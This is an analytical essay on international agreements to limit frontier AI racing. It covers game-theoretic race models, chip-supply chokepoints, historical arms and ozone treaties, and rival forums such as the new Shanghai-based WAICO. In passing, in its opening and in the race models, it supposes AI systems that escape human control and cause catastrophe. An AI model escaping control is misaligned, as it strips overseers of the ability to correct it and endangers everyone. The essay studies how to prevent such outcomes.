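Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the payoffs. They argue that a race raises the risk of catastrophe for the winner too, for example through systems that escape control or a preventive war, and that if one side slows down, the other is less likely to race. If they are right, the situation may not be a prisoner's dilemma. In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) finds that concern for relative gains does much less harm in that case, and that it also matters less when there are more than two competitors.

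A calculation, which is not Snidal's own, shows why having more powers helps cooperation. A deal gives each of two partners 10, and every state values the outcome at its own gain minus the average gain of the others. If there are only two powers, the deal is worth 10 − 10 = 0 to each. If there are five, one of the other four gained 10 and three gained nothing, an average of 2.5, so the deal is worth 7.5 to each partner. Each outsider gained nothing while the other four gained 5 on average, so the deal is worth −5 to it.

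This also explains why outsiders form rival blocs:

| Deals in a world of five | Each partner | Each state left out |
|---|---|---|
| Two states make a deal | 7.5 | −5 |
| Two other states make a rival deal | 2.5 | −10 |
| The first pair admits a third state instead | 5 | −7.5 |
| All five join one deal | 0 | None left out |

Two outsiders move from −5 to 2.5 by pairing up. The first pair would most like to keep everyone out, but they would rather admit one outsider and keep 5 each than face a rival bloc and fall to 2.5. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization when Western governments already had their own meetings and institutes, which fits this pattern, though China also has other reasons for the proposal.

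The last row of the table shows a problem with universal membership. When all states gain equally, none improves its position relative to the others, so a state that cares only about its rank is as indifferent as it was with only two states. Real governments care about both rank and results, so equal gains still give them some reason to sign.

A more serious objection is that the calculation assumes only the partners benefit. In a project summary on CORDIS, the European Union's database of funded research, a researcher argues that Snidal's conclusions fail for public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they contribute. The summary rests on a master's thesis, but the point is easy to check. Suppose two of five states limit their training runs. The lower risk of disaster is worth 10 to each of the five, and each partner gives up 4 by limiting its runs. Each partner nets 6 while the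 other four states average 9, so its relative gain is −3. Each outsider gets 10 while the other four average 8, so its relative gain is 2. If the partners were the only two states, each would have a relative gain of 0, so when the benefit is public, more outsiders make the deal less attractive.

The calculation depends on what the agreement provides. Access to chips or shared research goes only to members, as in Snidal's favourable case. A limit on frontier training mostly provides a public good, so members have reason either to make others accept the limit or to add benefits that outsiders cannot get.

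### What the race models add

These calculations treat the benefit of a deal as fixed. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) instead ask how much danger competitors create without one. In their model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is drawn at random between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

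A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 it does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means that skill matters much more than corner-cutting. At μ = 1, a team that drops all precautions gains as much as it would by moving from the bottom of the capability range to the top. At μ = 4, dropping all precautions gains it a quarter as much as that move would.

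Armstrong and colleagues work out the equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety, for three states of knowledge. Writing K for *e*(*n* − 1) + 1, the probability of disaster is:

- If teams know nobody's capability, even their own: 1 − μ/(*en*), or 0 once μ reaches *en*.
- If each knows only its own: 1 − *n*μ/[(*n* + 1)K] when μ is below K, and Kⁿ/[(*n* + 1)μⁿ] otherwise.
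- If everyone knows everyone's: 1 − μ/[*e*(*n* + 1)] when μ is below *e*. Otherwise add (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/[*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ] to that.

With enmity at 0.5, the formulas give these risks:

| Importance of skill | What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1 | Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| μ = 1 | Own capability | 56% | 72% |
| μ = 1 | Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |
| μ = 4 | Nothing | 0% | 0% |
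| μ = 4 | Own capability | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| μ = 4 | Everyone's capability | 12% | 27% |

Five teams are usually more dangerous than two. The reason is clearest when every team can see the others' capabilities. The leader then sets its safety at its lead over the second team divided by *e*, and the average lead shrinks from μ/3 with two teams to μ/6 with five. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

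The absolute numbers mean little because nobody can measure μ or *e* for real developers. The direction of the result is more useful, and it favours having fewer competitors. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge.

Their most surprising claim is that knowledge is dangerous. The table shows that the safest case is always the one in which nobody knows anything, but between the other two the order changes with μ. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, look more closely at this. They model two states and drop the assumption that the better performer always wins. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, the first state wins with probability

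exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)]

where *m* measures how decisive the race is. At *m* = 0 the winner is a matter of luck. As *m* grows, a small lead becomes almost certain to win.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities makes states compete less if they are far apart but cut safety sharply if they are close. The first effect is larger unless the race is very decisive, so openness is usually safer than secrecy. In the example they plot, with μ = 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, openness becomes riskier than secrecy when decisiveness, *m*, exceeds about 6. Even then, openness may add little risk. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, which describe a race that the best performer always wins, give a risk of 49.5% for the same μ and enmity whether or not the two states can see each other's capabilities.

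Emery-Xu and colleagues chose their historical cases to illustrate the model, so the cases do not test it. In one case, secrecy fed the missile race. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles in a hurry. By 1961, when American officials learned the truth, the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. In another case, the launch of Sputnik openly showed the United States that it was slightly behind, and President Eisenhower sped up a satellite programme he had given low priority.

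The United States and China look more like the Sputnik case, with a gap of several months that both can roughly see. This is only limited evidence that exchanging information about capabilities would make matters worse, because competitors in both models choose their safety once and cannot respond to what they later observe, whereas parties to an agreement watch each other for years.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can speed up or slow down at any time, and think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction *g* of the fastest possible pace of development, and a disaster becomes possible when the leading company gets ahead of it. If α is the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, then two companies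 level with the safety research do at least as well by keeping pace with it as by racing when

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

Here λ is the yearly risk of disaster from racing, expressed as a constant rate. The right-hand side is the profit growth the companies give up by slowing down. Suppose racing raises both companies' profits by 10% a year and safety research moves at 60% of racing speed. Slowing down then reduces growth by 4 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if racing carries a yearly disaster risk of at least about 4%.

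Fudenberg and Koh find that both racing and restraint can be stable at intermediate levels of risk. An agreement could help there simply by making each side expect restraint from the other. They also find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities for a time, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes a related problem at high risk, where each company would prefer to stop if and only if the others stop. When the companies cannot observe each other well, the result is a war of attrition in which each waits for the others to give up first. These models seem the better guide for parties to a lasting agreement, and they imply that openness helps as long as it comes with limits.

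### Two states, eleven companies

All these models treat each competitor as a single decision-maker. This poorly describes the United States, which has five leading developers, and China, which has six. If companies make the choices about safety, a deal between the two governments still leaves eleven teams in the race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when everyone's capability is known, μ is 4 and enmity is 0.5, the risk of disaster is 47% with eleven teams and 12% with two.

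The assumption of equal enmity also fails. An American company may mind losing to another American company much less than its government would mind losing to China. If enmity among the eleven were only 0.1, the risk would fall to 13%, about the same as for two states with an enmity of 0.5. Nobody knows the true figure, and competition for customers and investors could raise or lower it.

Companies' capabilities are also not independent. Companies hire each other's researchers, buy the same chips and train on each other's outputs, which keeps them closer together than random draws would be. The two leaders are often both American, so a treaty that removed China as a threat to the leader might not widen the leader's margin over the next company. A government may also not know its own companies' capabilities, but the models include secrecy only between countries.

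The number of signatories can therefore be a misleading basis for deciding membership. Two governments amount to two competitors if they control their developers, but may amount to eleven if they don't, and adding another twenty governments would do little to solve that problem.

Emery-Xu and colleagues give another reason to look beyond the leader. In an extension of their model, the losing state's tests can also cause a disaster. The larger the loser's share of the danger, the less safety each side chooses, because each side bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit. If an agreement restrained only the two or three leading companies, carelessness among the others would still give the leaders a reason to take fewer precautions.

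### A core of two

The case for starting with the two clear great powers, the United States and China, is strong because each has only the other to monitor, and both know who will punish a breach.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting with the United States and China on an Executive Council and aiming for worldwide membership. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that advocates halting the development of AI far more capable than people. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They expect a joint US–Chinese pause to last longer, but without enforcement elsewhere, the next country would reach the frontier in perhaps a couple of years.

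The "couple of years" is a rough guess, and the period would be shorter if the leaders published their models or let others rent their chips. Still, it suggests that a two-party deal could be useful even if it didn't last. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of when states deploy risky technologies, supports bringing weaker states in later. In its model, a lagging state with limited capability refrains from using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A third state far behind would then pose little immediate danger.

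The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty shows what can happen when a third state does catch up. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them. China was not bound by the treaty and built such missiles. In 2007 Washington and Moscow invited other countries to join, but none did. By then China had no reason to give up a large part of its arsenal in return for limits the other two had already accepted. Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that about 95% of China's missile force would have violated the treaty if China had been a member.

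The United States left the INF Treaty in August 2019. Its official reason was that Russia had developed a banned missile, so China's absence was not the only cause. But with China outside the treaty, American officials had less to lose by leaving, and some of them wanted to place the banned missiles in Asia. An AI agreement should therefore offer membership to likely third powers while they are still behind and the limit barely constrains them. The INF Treaty lasted three decades without China, but an AI agreement would probably have much less time, given how quickly followers have caught up with past frontier models.

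### Adding the states that hold the chokepoints

A chokepoint is a step in production that few suppliers control, so that each of them can hold up everyone further along. The main ones for frontier AI are these:

| Chokepoint | Main holders | What they can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-making equipment | Netherlands, Japan, United States | New machines, spare parts and servicing |
| Fabrication | Taiwan | Manufacture of the most advanced processors |
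| Memory | South Korea, United States | The stacked memory that AI chips need |
| Energy and sites | Gulf states, among many others | Electricity and land for large data centres |

The first three are much stronger than the fourth. ASML has a monopoly, and its customers also rely on its engineers to keep their machines running. Japanese companies dominate several of the chemicals and tools used alongside those machines. Taiwan's TSMC makes the great majority of the most advanced processors, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and the American firm Micron) make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. But a developer that is refused electricity in the Gulf can build in Texas instead.

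China holds a chokepoint too. It refines most of the world's rare earths, which are used in many components of chip-making machines. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on rare earth exports, but after Trump and Xi met, it suspended the controls for a year.

So far, Washington has directed most uses of this leverage. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has refused since 2019 to let ASML ship its most advanced machines to China. The United States restricted exports of AI chips and chip-making tools in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands added their own controls on equipment the following year. Washington can also apply its rules to foreign goods made with American technology, as it did in December 2024 when it restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, including memory made in South Korea. This power limits how far the middle powers could use their leverage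 against the United States. ASML buys the light sources for its best machines from its own subsidiary in California, so a Dutch threat to cut off American chipmakers would not be very credible.

Countries that use leverage against China can also suffer losses when it retaliates. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, European carmakers began to run short of chips, and the Dutch government suspended the order that gave it control in November. A government that agrees to cut off violators of an AI agreement would want the other members to share such losses.

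Middle powers have largely asked for what they lack, which for India and the Gulf states is mainly computing power. In January 2025 the Biden administration proposed to give 18 allies almost free access to American AI chips and to cap sales to most other countries. Poland, which was on the capped list, protested, and the European Commission objected that the rule split the EU's single market. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May. South Korea has repeatedly sought exemptions so that Samsung and SK Hynix can keep their factories in China supplied with American equipment. At Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, made the general case for including middle powers in negotiations, urging them to act together because those not at the table are "on the menu".

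Scher and colleagues expect to admit other states with "specific leverage over AI development" to the governing council, and would reward ordinary members with security and access to AI infrastructure. But they want as few states as possible to have a say over changes to the agreement, so that it can adapt quickly. Middle powers may resist that, because a government that has to stop its most valuable exports when the council finds a violation will probably demand a vote on the finding.

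Beijing has a different complaint, because the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea are all American allies. A larger core made up of them would look to China like an American coalition with China added. Research ties are slightly more mixed. Gallo and colleagues' study of joint papers and citations found that AI research in six countries (the Netherlands, Japan, France, Italy, Canada and Israel) grew closer to both the United States and China, while South Korea and Taiwan moved towards China and away from the United States. The data on joint papers predate the main export controls, and research ties did not keep the Dutch or the Japanese from adopting those controls. Those ties may still make a Dutch or Japanese official more acceptable to Beijing as a go-between. China is also likely to insist on voting rules that prevent a majority of the other members from outvoting it.

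Taiwan is the hardest case. Its factories make its compliance more important than the signature of any state except the two leaders, but China would not sign a treaty that treated Taiwan as a state. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. In trade, governments got around the question of statehood by admitting Taiwan to the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", a few weeks after China joined. An AI agreement could use the same formula, or the United States could promise to ensure that TSMC complied, since TSMC depends on American tools and customers. China might well reject such a promise because it would confirm an American role in Taiwan's affairs.

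With more members in the core, somebody has to decide how much each may have. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did this openly by limiting the battleships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy to an approximate ratio of 5:5:3:1.67:1.67. The ratio directly addressed concerns about relative gains, since each navy could see that the others would not overtake it. Japan accepted its lower number partly because the United States and Britain promised not to fortify most of their bases in the western Pacific, which made a fleet three-fifths the size of either of theirs more effective in Japan's own waters.

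The treaty stopped a battleship race for more than a decade. But it capped the size of cruisers and not their number, so the navies competed in building cruisers until another treaty in 1930. The Japanese navy also resented a ratio that marked it as inferior. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would withdraw, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

A ratio for AI computing power would face both problems from the start. A ratio set at the present balance of about 16 to 1 would give China 6% of the American share, whereas Japan found 60% humiliating. A more generous ratio would mean letting China buy or build many more chips, and American officials who oppose chip exports would object. Rules that apply equally to each training run, whatever a country's total computing power, avoid formally ranking one country below another. But China knows that such rules would leave the larger American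 stock in place.

### Bringing in everyone else

Universal membership would prevent developers from escaping the rules by moving. It would also bring the difficulties that Oye, Axelrod and Keohane describe, since 193 states form 18,528 pairs. Most of those states, however, have no frontier developer and few advanced chips, so they would need to promise little more than not to host forbidden training runs and to report large chip purchases. Those promises are much easier to check than a limit on research, so adding these states need not make the agreement proportionately harder to run.

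States outside the agreement need a reason to join. In the earlier example of a public good, a state that stayed outside benefited from the lower risk of disaster and avoided the loss of 4 that came with restraint. A penalty of more than 4 for staying outside would make joining the better choice.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, used such a penalty. Members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members, and later to stop exporting to them, so a country outside the protocol lost its customers and suppliers as others joined. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that once enough countries belonged, each remaining one did better by joining, and members seldom had to impose the penalty.

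The protocol also limited the risk of moving first by taking effect only when at least eleven states, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for the change. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified. Taiwan could not join but followed the limits, partly to protect its exports.

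Scher and colleagues want export controls on AI chips and the inputs for making them. The United States and China cannot credibly threaten to cut off an outsider's chips unless the middle powers that control chokepoints in the chip supply chain (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan) take part, or the United States compels their companies to. It would therefore make sense to bring these four in soon after the United States and China, and certainly before asking the rest of the world to join.

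The comparison with ozone is favourable in some ways. Few companies make advanced chips, just as few made the chemicals, and both products are easier to control than their many uses. But chemical companies could sell substitutes, and no government thought that giving up the chemicals would put it at a military disadvantage. A country can also keep using chips it bought before the agreement and download models already published. If China succeeded in building its own chip industry and then left the agreement, the penalty would weaken further because countries outside the agreement would have a second supplier. The trade measure is most effective while only a few countries can make the chips.

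## Choosing between rival forums and regional blocs

Governments that want to negotiate about frontier AI can choose among the United Nations, the OECD, the G7, a Council of Europe treaty, a series of summits, several regional blocs and, since July 2026, a Chinese-led organisation in Shanghai. None of these has authority over the others. The choice affects the result because each has different members and makes decisions differently.

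### What states gain by changing forums

Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term "regime complex" for a set of overlapping institutions in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004). A 1992 biodiversity treaty recognised each state's sovereign rights over the plants on its territory, which suited countries with rich plant life. A 1994 trade agreement required its members to protect new plant varieties through patents or a similar system, which suited countries with large seed companies. Neither treaty overrode the other, so governments had to work out the conflicts as they applied both.

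In a regime complex, a state can go forum shopping, which means taking an issue to the institution whose members and rules favour its position. In 1996, for example, consensus-based talks in Geneva produced only partial restrictions on landmines. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a full ban elsewhere, and 122 signed it in December 1997, but the United States, Russia and China did not. The ban was still worth having because many countries that had used mines gave them up, but a frontier AI treaty without the United States and China would leave nearly every frontier developer outside its rules.

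A government that likes none of the existing forums can found another. Julia Morse and Robert Keohane call this "competitive regime creation" in *Contested Multilateralism* (2014). Germany did this in 2009, when it led the founding of the International Renewable Energy Agency because it thought the existing energy agency favoured fossil fuels and nuclear power. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, by Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), treats the new body in Shanghai as another example.

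A single central body would leave much less room for such manoeuvres. Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp weighed that option in two papers in 2020, one of them *Fragmentation and the Future*. A central body would have more authority, and poor countries could send one delegation where they now need several. But it would be slow to set up and hard to change, and a state or industry that captured it would control the whole system. It would also have to choose between strict rules that keep states out and rules that are mild enough for everyone but achieve little. Cihon and his co-authors concluded that fragmentation has real drawbacks but lets competing forums experiment and adapt.

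Slow negotiation is a particular problem for frontier AI. The Council of Europe spent about two years negotiating its AI treaty, longer than trailing developers have usually taken to match a frontier model. Still, a few things need to be the same everywhere. If two forums defined a restricted training run differently, a developer could look for a country that applied the looser definition.

Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg coded more than a hundred AI institutions in *The Emerging Regime Complex for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Guey and colleagues report that the study found no hierarchy among the institutions, a concentration in Europe and little division of labour. Because so many institutions do similar work, a negotiator's choice depends mostly on who belongs to each one and who can block its decisions.

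The concentration in Europe also helps explain why China found willing partners. Natorski notes that only a few states participate actively and continuously in the most important AI initiatives. In 2024 a UN advisory body examined seven leading initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries, mostly in the developing world, belonged to none of them.

### Fifteen institutions on one scale

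Guey and colleagues, of Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, finished their draft in June 2026, a month before governments signed the treaty creating the Shanghai organisation. To show where the new organisation would stand among existing institutions, they chose fifteen prominent laws, declarations and organisations and coded each from a public document.

They recorded what a state must do or be to enter, and scored the breadth of membership from 0 (a club) to 1 (universal). Formalisation runs from 0 to 5, with one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. They also gave each text 0, 0.5 or 1 for its emphasis on each of seven groups of principles, and combined five of these into an index:

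orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A separate score from 0 to 2 measures how much a text stresses closing the gap between rich and poor countries.

| Instrument or institution | Entry | Orientation | Breadth | Development | Formalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization (as proposed) | Open | +2.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
| BRICS statement | Club | +2.0 | 0.40 | 2 | 1 |
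| China's Global AI Governance Initiative | Open | +1.5 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
| African Union strategy | Regional | +1.5 | 0.33 | 2 | 2 |
| UNESCO recommendation | Open | +1.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 3 |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Open | 0.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 3 |
| ASEAN guide | Regional | 0.0 | 0.33 | 1 | 2 |
| Seoul summit | Club | −0.5 | 0.55 | 1 | 2 |
| Bletchley summit | Club | −1.0 | 0.60 | 0 | 2 |
| Global Partnership on AI | Shared values | −1.0 | 0.50 | 1 | 4 |
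| OECD principles | Capability | −1.0 | 0.50 | 0 | 4 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Shared values | −1.0 | 0.25 | 0 | 3 |
| G7 Hiroshima process | Shared values | −1.5 | 0.30 | 0 | 3 |
| Council of Europe convention | Shared values | −1.5 | 0.40 | 0 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | Regional | −2.0 | 0.33 | 0 | 5 |

Only the Shanghai organisation and the 2023 Chinese initiative that led to it combine universal membership with a strong emphasis on sovereignty and development. Guey and colleagues conclude that a second "pole" is forming in AI governance, opposed to the Western one, which is built on rights and safety.

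The EU AI Act, at one end of the index, can score −2.0 only with full marks for rights and safety and none for the other three criteria, or 0 − (1 + 1). Several combinations give the +2.0 at the other end. The Chinese action plan of July 2025, one of the founding texts, lists sovereignty, development, open cooperation, and "safety and controllability" among its principles. Full marks for all four and none for rights would give (1 + 1 + 1) − (0 + 1) = +2.0. On that reading, the texts at opposite ends of the index have the same safety score and differ only on the other four criteria.

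The index treats rights and safety as one thing, which is a serious defect for anyone looking for common ground on frontier AI, because it hides any agreement on safety between states that disagree about rights. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which scores −1.0, and proposed an organisation that scores +2.0. A text only about privacy and a text only about catastrophic accidents would both score −1.0. Separate scores would be more useful, though two texts with the same safety score could still use "safety" in different senses, as Guo and Zhang's comparison of official texts suggests.

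The scale is also lopsided. It runs from −2 to +3 because three principles raise the score and two lower it, so a text that gave full weight to all five would score +1.0, the same as UNESCO's recommendation. Guey and colleagues acknowledge that other readers might score the texts differently and that they did not test whether independent coders would agree. They also compare a founding statement with finished laws, which tend to be more specific.

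The Shanghai organisation scored 1 for formalisation in June, level with the BRICS statement and China's 2023 initiative. The treaty signed in July provides for all five items on the list, so the organisation would now score 5, as high as the AI Act. However, the measure counts formal provisions, and the organisation still has to hire its staff and collect its first contributions.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

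Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation, known as WAICO, at Shanghai's annual AI conference in July 2025. No country had formally announced its membership before the signing ceremony, according to Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed. Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan sent deputy prime ministers, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) records. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists all 37:

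| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, with Russia | Russia, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, China, Pakistan, Oman, Myanmar, Laos, Cambodia, Malaysia, Indonesia | Iran, Vietnam, Brunei |
| Africa | Algeria, Senegal, Ethiopia, Cameroon, Kenya, Congo (Brazzaville), Zambia, Mozambique, Lesotho, South Africa | Sudan, Togo, Tanzania |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
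| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

China's legislature ratified the treaty on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026) reports that three days later a foreign ministry spokesman called China the first country to ratify it. He put the number of founding members at 38, one more than SESEC lists. The treaty takes effect after three ratifications, so it then needed two more.

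Magliveras, a professor of international law, reviews the treaty article by article (2026). The treaty gives WAICO four purposes: making AI available to all, widening cooperation, closing the gap in access, and addressing risks together. Its functions include matching countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, training people, coordinating technical standards, and supporting open-source development. WAICO may deal only with civilian AI. In Magliveras's account, none of its functions involves limiting the training of models or inspecting data centres.

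The treaty creates a Secretariat and a Council of all members. The Council's quorum is two-thirds of the members, and it tries to decide by consensus. If every effort at consensus fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide, so a decision can pass with the support of less than half of the membership. With 38 members, the quorum is 26, and 18 votes are enough if everyone present votes. With the original 29, the quorum is 20, and 14 votes are enough (Magliveras gives 13, which is slightly less than two-thirds).

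Magliveras worries that WAICO could start work with three members, two of whom would make a quorum, and that a single vote could then carry a decision. That would happen only if the other member present abstained, because one vote out of two falls short of the required two-thirds. But he is right that an organisation of three would have little claim to represent the world. It is more surprising that China accepted a rule that lets the other members outvote it. China presumably expects few members to try, since it founded and hosts the organisation.

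Any state can join with the Council's approval, and members can leave with at least one year's notice. The Council sets annual contributions based on the Universal Postal Union's contribution classes. It may also accept money from outside governments, companies and individuals, if the money does not distort WAICO's purposes. Chinese AI companies could gain influence through such funding.

Guey and colleagues made three predictions that the treaty and the roster can now test:

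- **Members will mostly be developing countries absent from Western-led bodies.** This is largely correct, and no country on SESEC's list belongs to the OECD. But several large developing countries are missing too, including India, Nigeria, Egypt and Mexico.
- **WAICO will set no political condition for entry.** This is correct. Magliveras finds no criteria for membership in the treaty.
- **Few members will also belong to the Global Partnership on AI.** Only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia do. But when the partnership merged with the OECD's AI work in 2024, it had just six members from outside the OECD, and these are three of them.

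All three predictions did well, but they would also hold if WAICO were simply a gathering of countries already close to China, which would make it much less of a new pole. SESEC notes a resemblance to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure lending. A harder test would be whether the members later vote together at the UN or adopt Chinese technical standards when alternatives are available.

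Some members have not chosen one side. Georgia has signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, and Kenya belongs to the network of AI safety institutes. Counting the three members that belong to the Global Partnership, five countries could carry a proposal between the two groups.

Guey and colleagues consider whether WAICO will compete with Western bodies, complement the UN or coordinate developing countries. They think coordinating developing countries fits best and describe WAICO as "a caucus with an address". Chinese officials stress its role as a complement to the UN. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, calling WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative. Magliveras expects WAICO to bring its own rules into UN discussions if it can produce any.

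For frontier AI, WAICO's membership matters more than any of these labels. China is the only member with frontier developers, and none of the main suppliers of advanced chips or the machines that make them has joined. WAICO therefore cannot limit frontier development, except perhaps in China. It could be useful for securing a smaller promise from members not to host training runs forbidden elsewhere, because it already includes dozens of governments that a US–Chinese agreement would eventually need. China can offer them AI training in return. Xi Jinping announced 5,000 training places for developing countries the day after the signing, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026).

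### What the other forums can deliver

| Forum | Members | How it decides | Treatment of frontier risk | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | 40 experts on the panel; all UN members in the Dialogue | The General Assembly votes; the Dialogue makes no binding rules | The panel assesses civilian AI only | Panel appointed in February 2026; first Dialogue in July |
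| Council of Europe convention | 46 member states, and others that helped to draft it | Consensus among the drafters | Rights come first; most research before release is exempt | No ratifications by August 2026 |
| G7 | Seven rich democracies, with the EU | Consensus | A voluntary code for developers of advanced models | Code published in October 2023 |
| OECD | 38 mostly rich states | Mutual agreement, but abstaining does not block | General principles | Principles of 2019, revised in 2024 |
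| BRICS | Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and newer members | Consensus | Mainly access and development | Leaders' statement of July 2025 |
| ASEAN | 11 Southeast Asian states | Consensus | Voluntary advice, including on generative AI | Guide of 2024, later expanded |
| African Union | 55 states | Consensus, or two-thirds if that fails | Mainly skills, data and computing power | Continental strategy of 2024 |
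| Summits from Bletchley to New Delhi | Whoever the host invites | Each state signs or declines | Central at first, weaker since 2025 | Declarations without legal force |

The UN is the only one of these forums that includes every great and middle power in this field except Taiwan. The General Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue without a vote in August 2025. When it appointed the panel's 40 experts on 12 February 2026, the United States forced a vote and lost 117 to 2. Only Paraguay sided with the United States, whose European and Asian allies voted with China and Russia.

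Nine days later, the United States and China were both among the more than 80 countries that endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration. Washington evidently objects more to a permanent UN role than to a mild joint statement, which fits Trump's later attack on "globalist regulation". The panel can still publish an assessment that scientists in both countries find credible. But it cannot make American companies show it their unreleased models, and Magliveras doubts that any of the UN's AI initiatives can lead to binding rules.

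The summits show what each power will sign when nobody can outvote it:

| Summit text | United States | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023: frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024: work on shared thresholds for severe risks | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| Paris, February 2025: inclusive and sustainable AI | Declined | Signed | Declined |
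| New Delhi, February 2026: wider access, and secure and trustworthy AI | Signed | Signed | Signed |

The Seoul text came closest to a rule for frontier models, but China did not join it. The two texts that both great powers signed committed them to almost nothing. The summits' focus also depends heavily on the host, since Britain made safety the main subject and India preferred development. The summits have worked well for getting voluntary promises from companies, but they have no staff to follow up on governments' promises.

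BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a security and economic bloc led by China and Russia, mostly produce statements that any member can accept. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* reproduces the SCO's declaration, which calls for respect for sovereignty and a balance between development and security. India belongs to both blocs but has not joined WAICO, so the blocs give China a way to get Indian support for a text.

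Clubs can be useful even when a necessary power is outside them. The OECD adopted its AI principles in May 2019 without China or Russia. The following month the G20, which includes both countries, adopted principles drawn from the OECD's. A small group can draft quickly and then offer its text to a larger one, although this worked in 2019 partly because the principles were general.

### How consensus weakened the Council of Europe's treaty

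The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, wanted a binding treaty. Fifty-seven countries took part in the negotiations, according to Invezz's *US, Britain, and EU sign first international AI treaty for responsible development* (2024). GPPi's *Global AI regulation at a time of transformation* (2026) describes the result as a compromise, with binding commitments but trade-offs made to reach consensus.

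Consensus among 57 countries is hard to reach even when almost all of them agree. If each has an independent 1% chance of finding a clause unacceptable, the chance that at least one objects is 44%. At 5% each, it is 95%. Real governments do not decide independently, and an isolated objector often gives way, though a large state has much less reason to do so.

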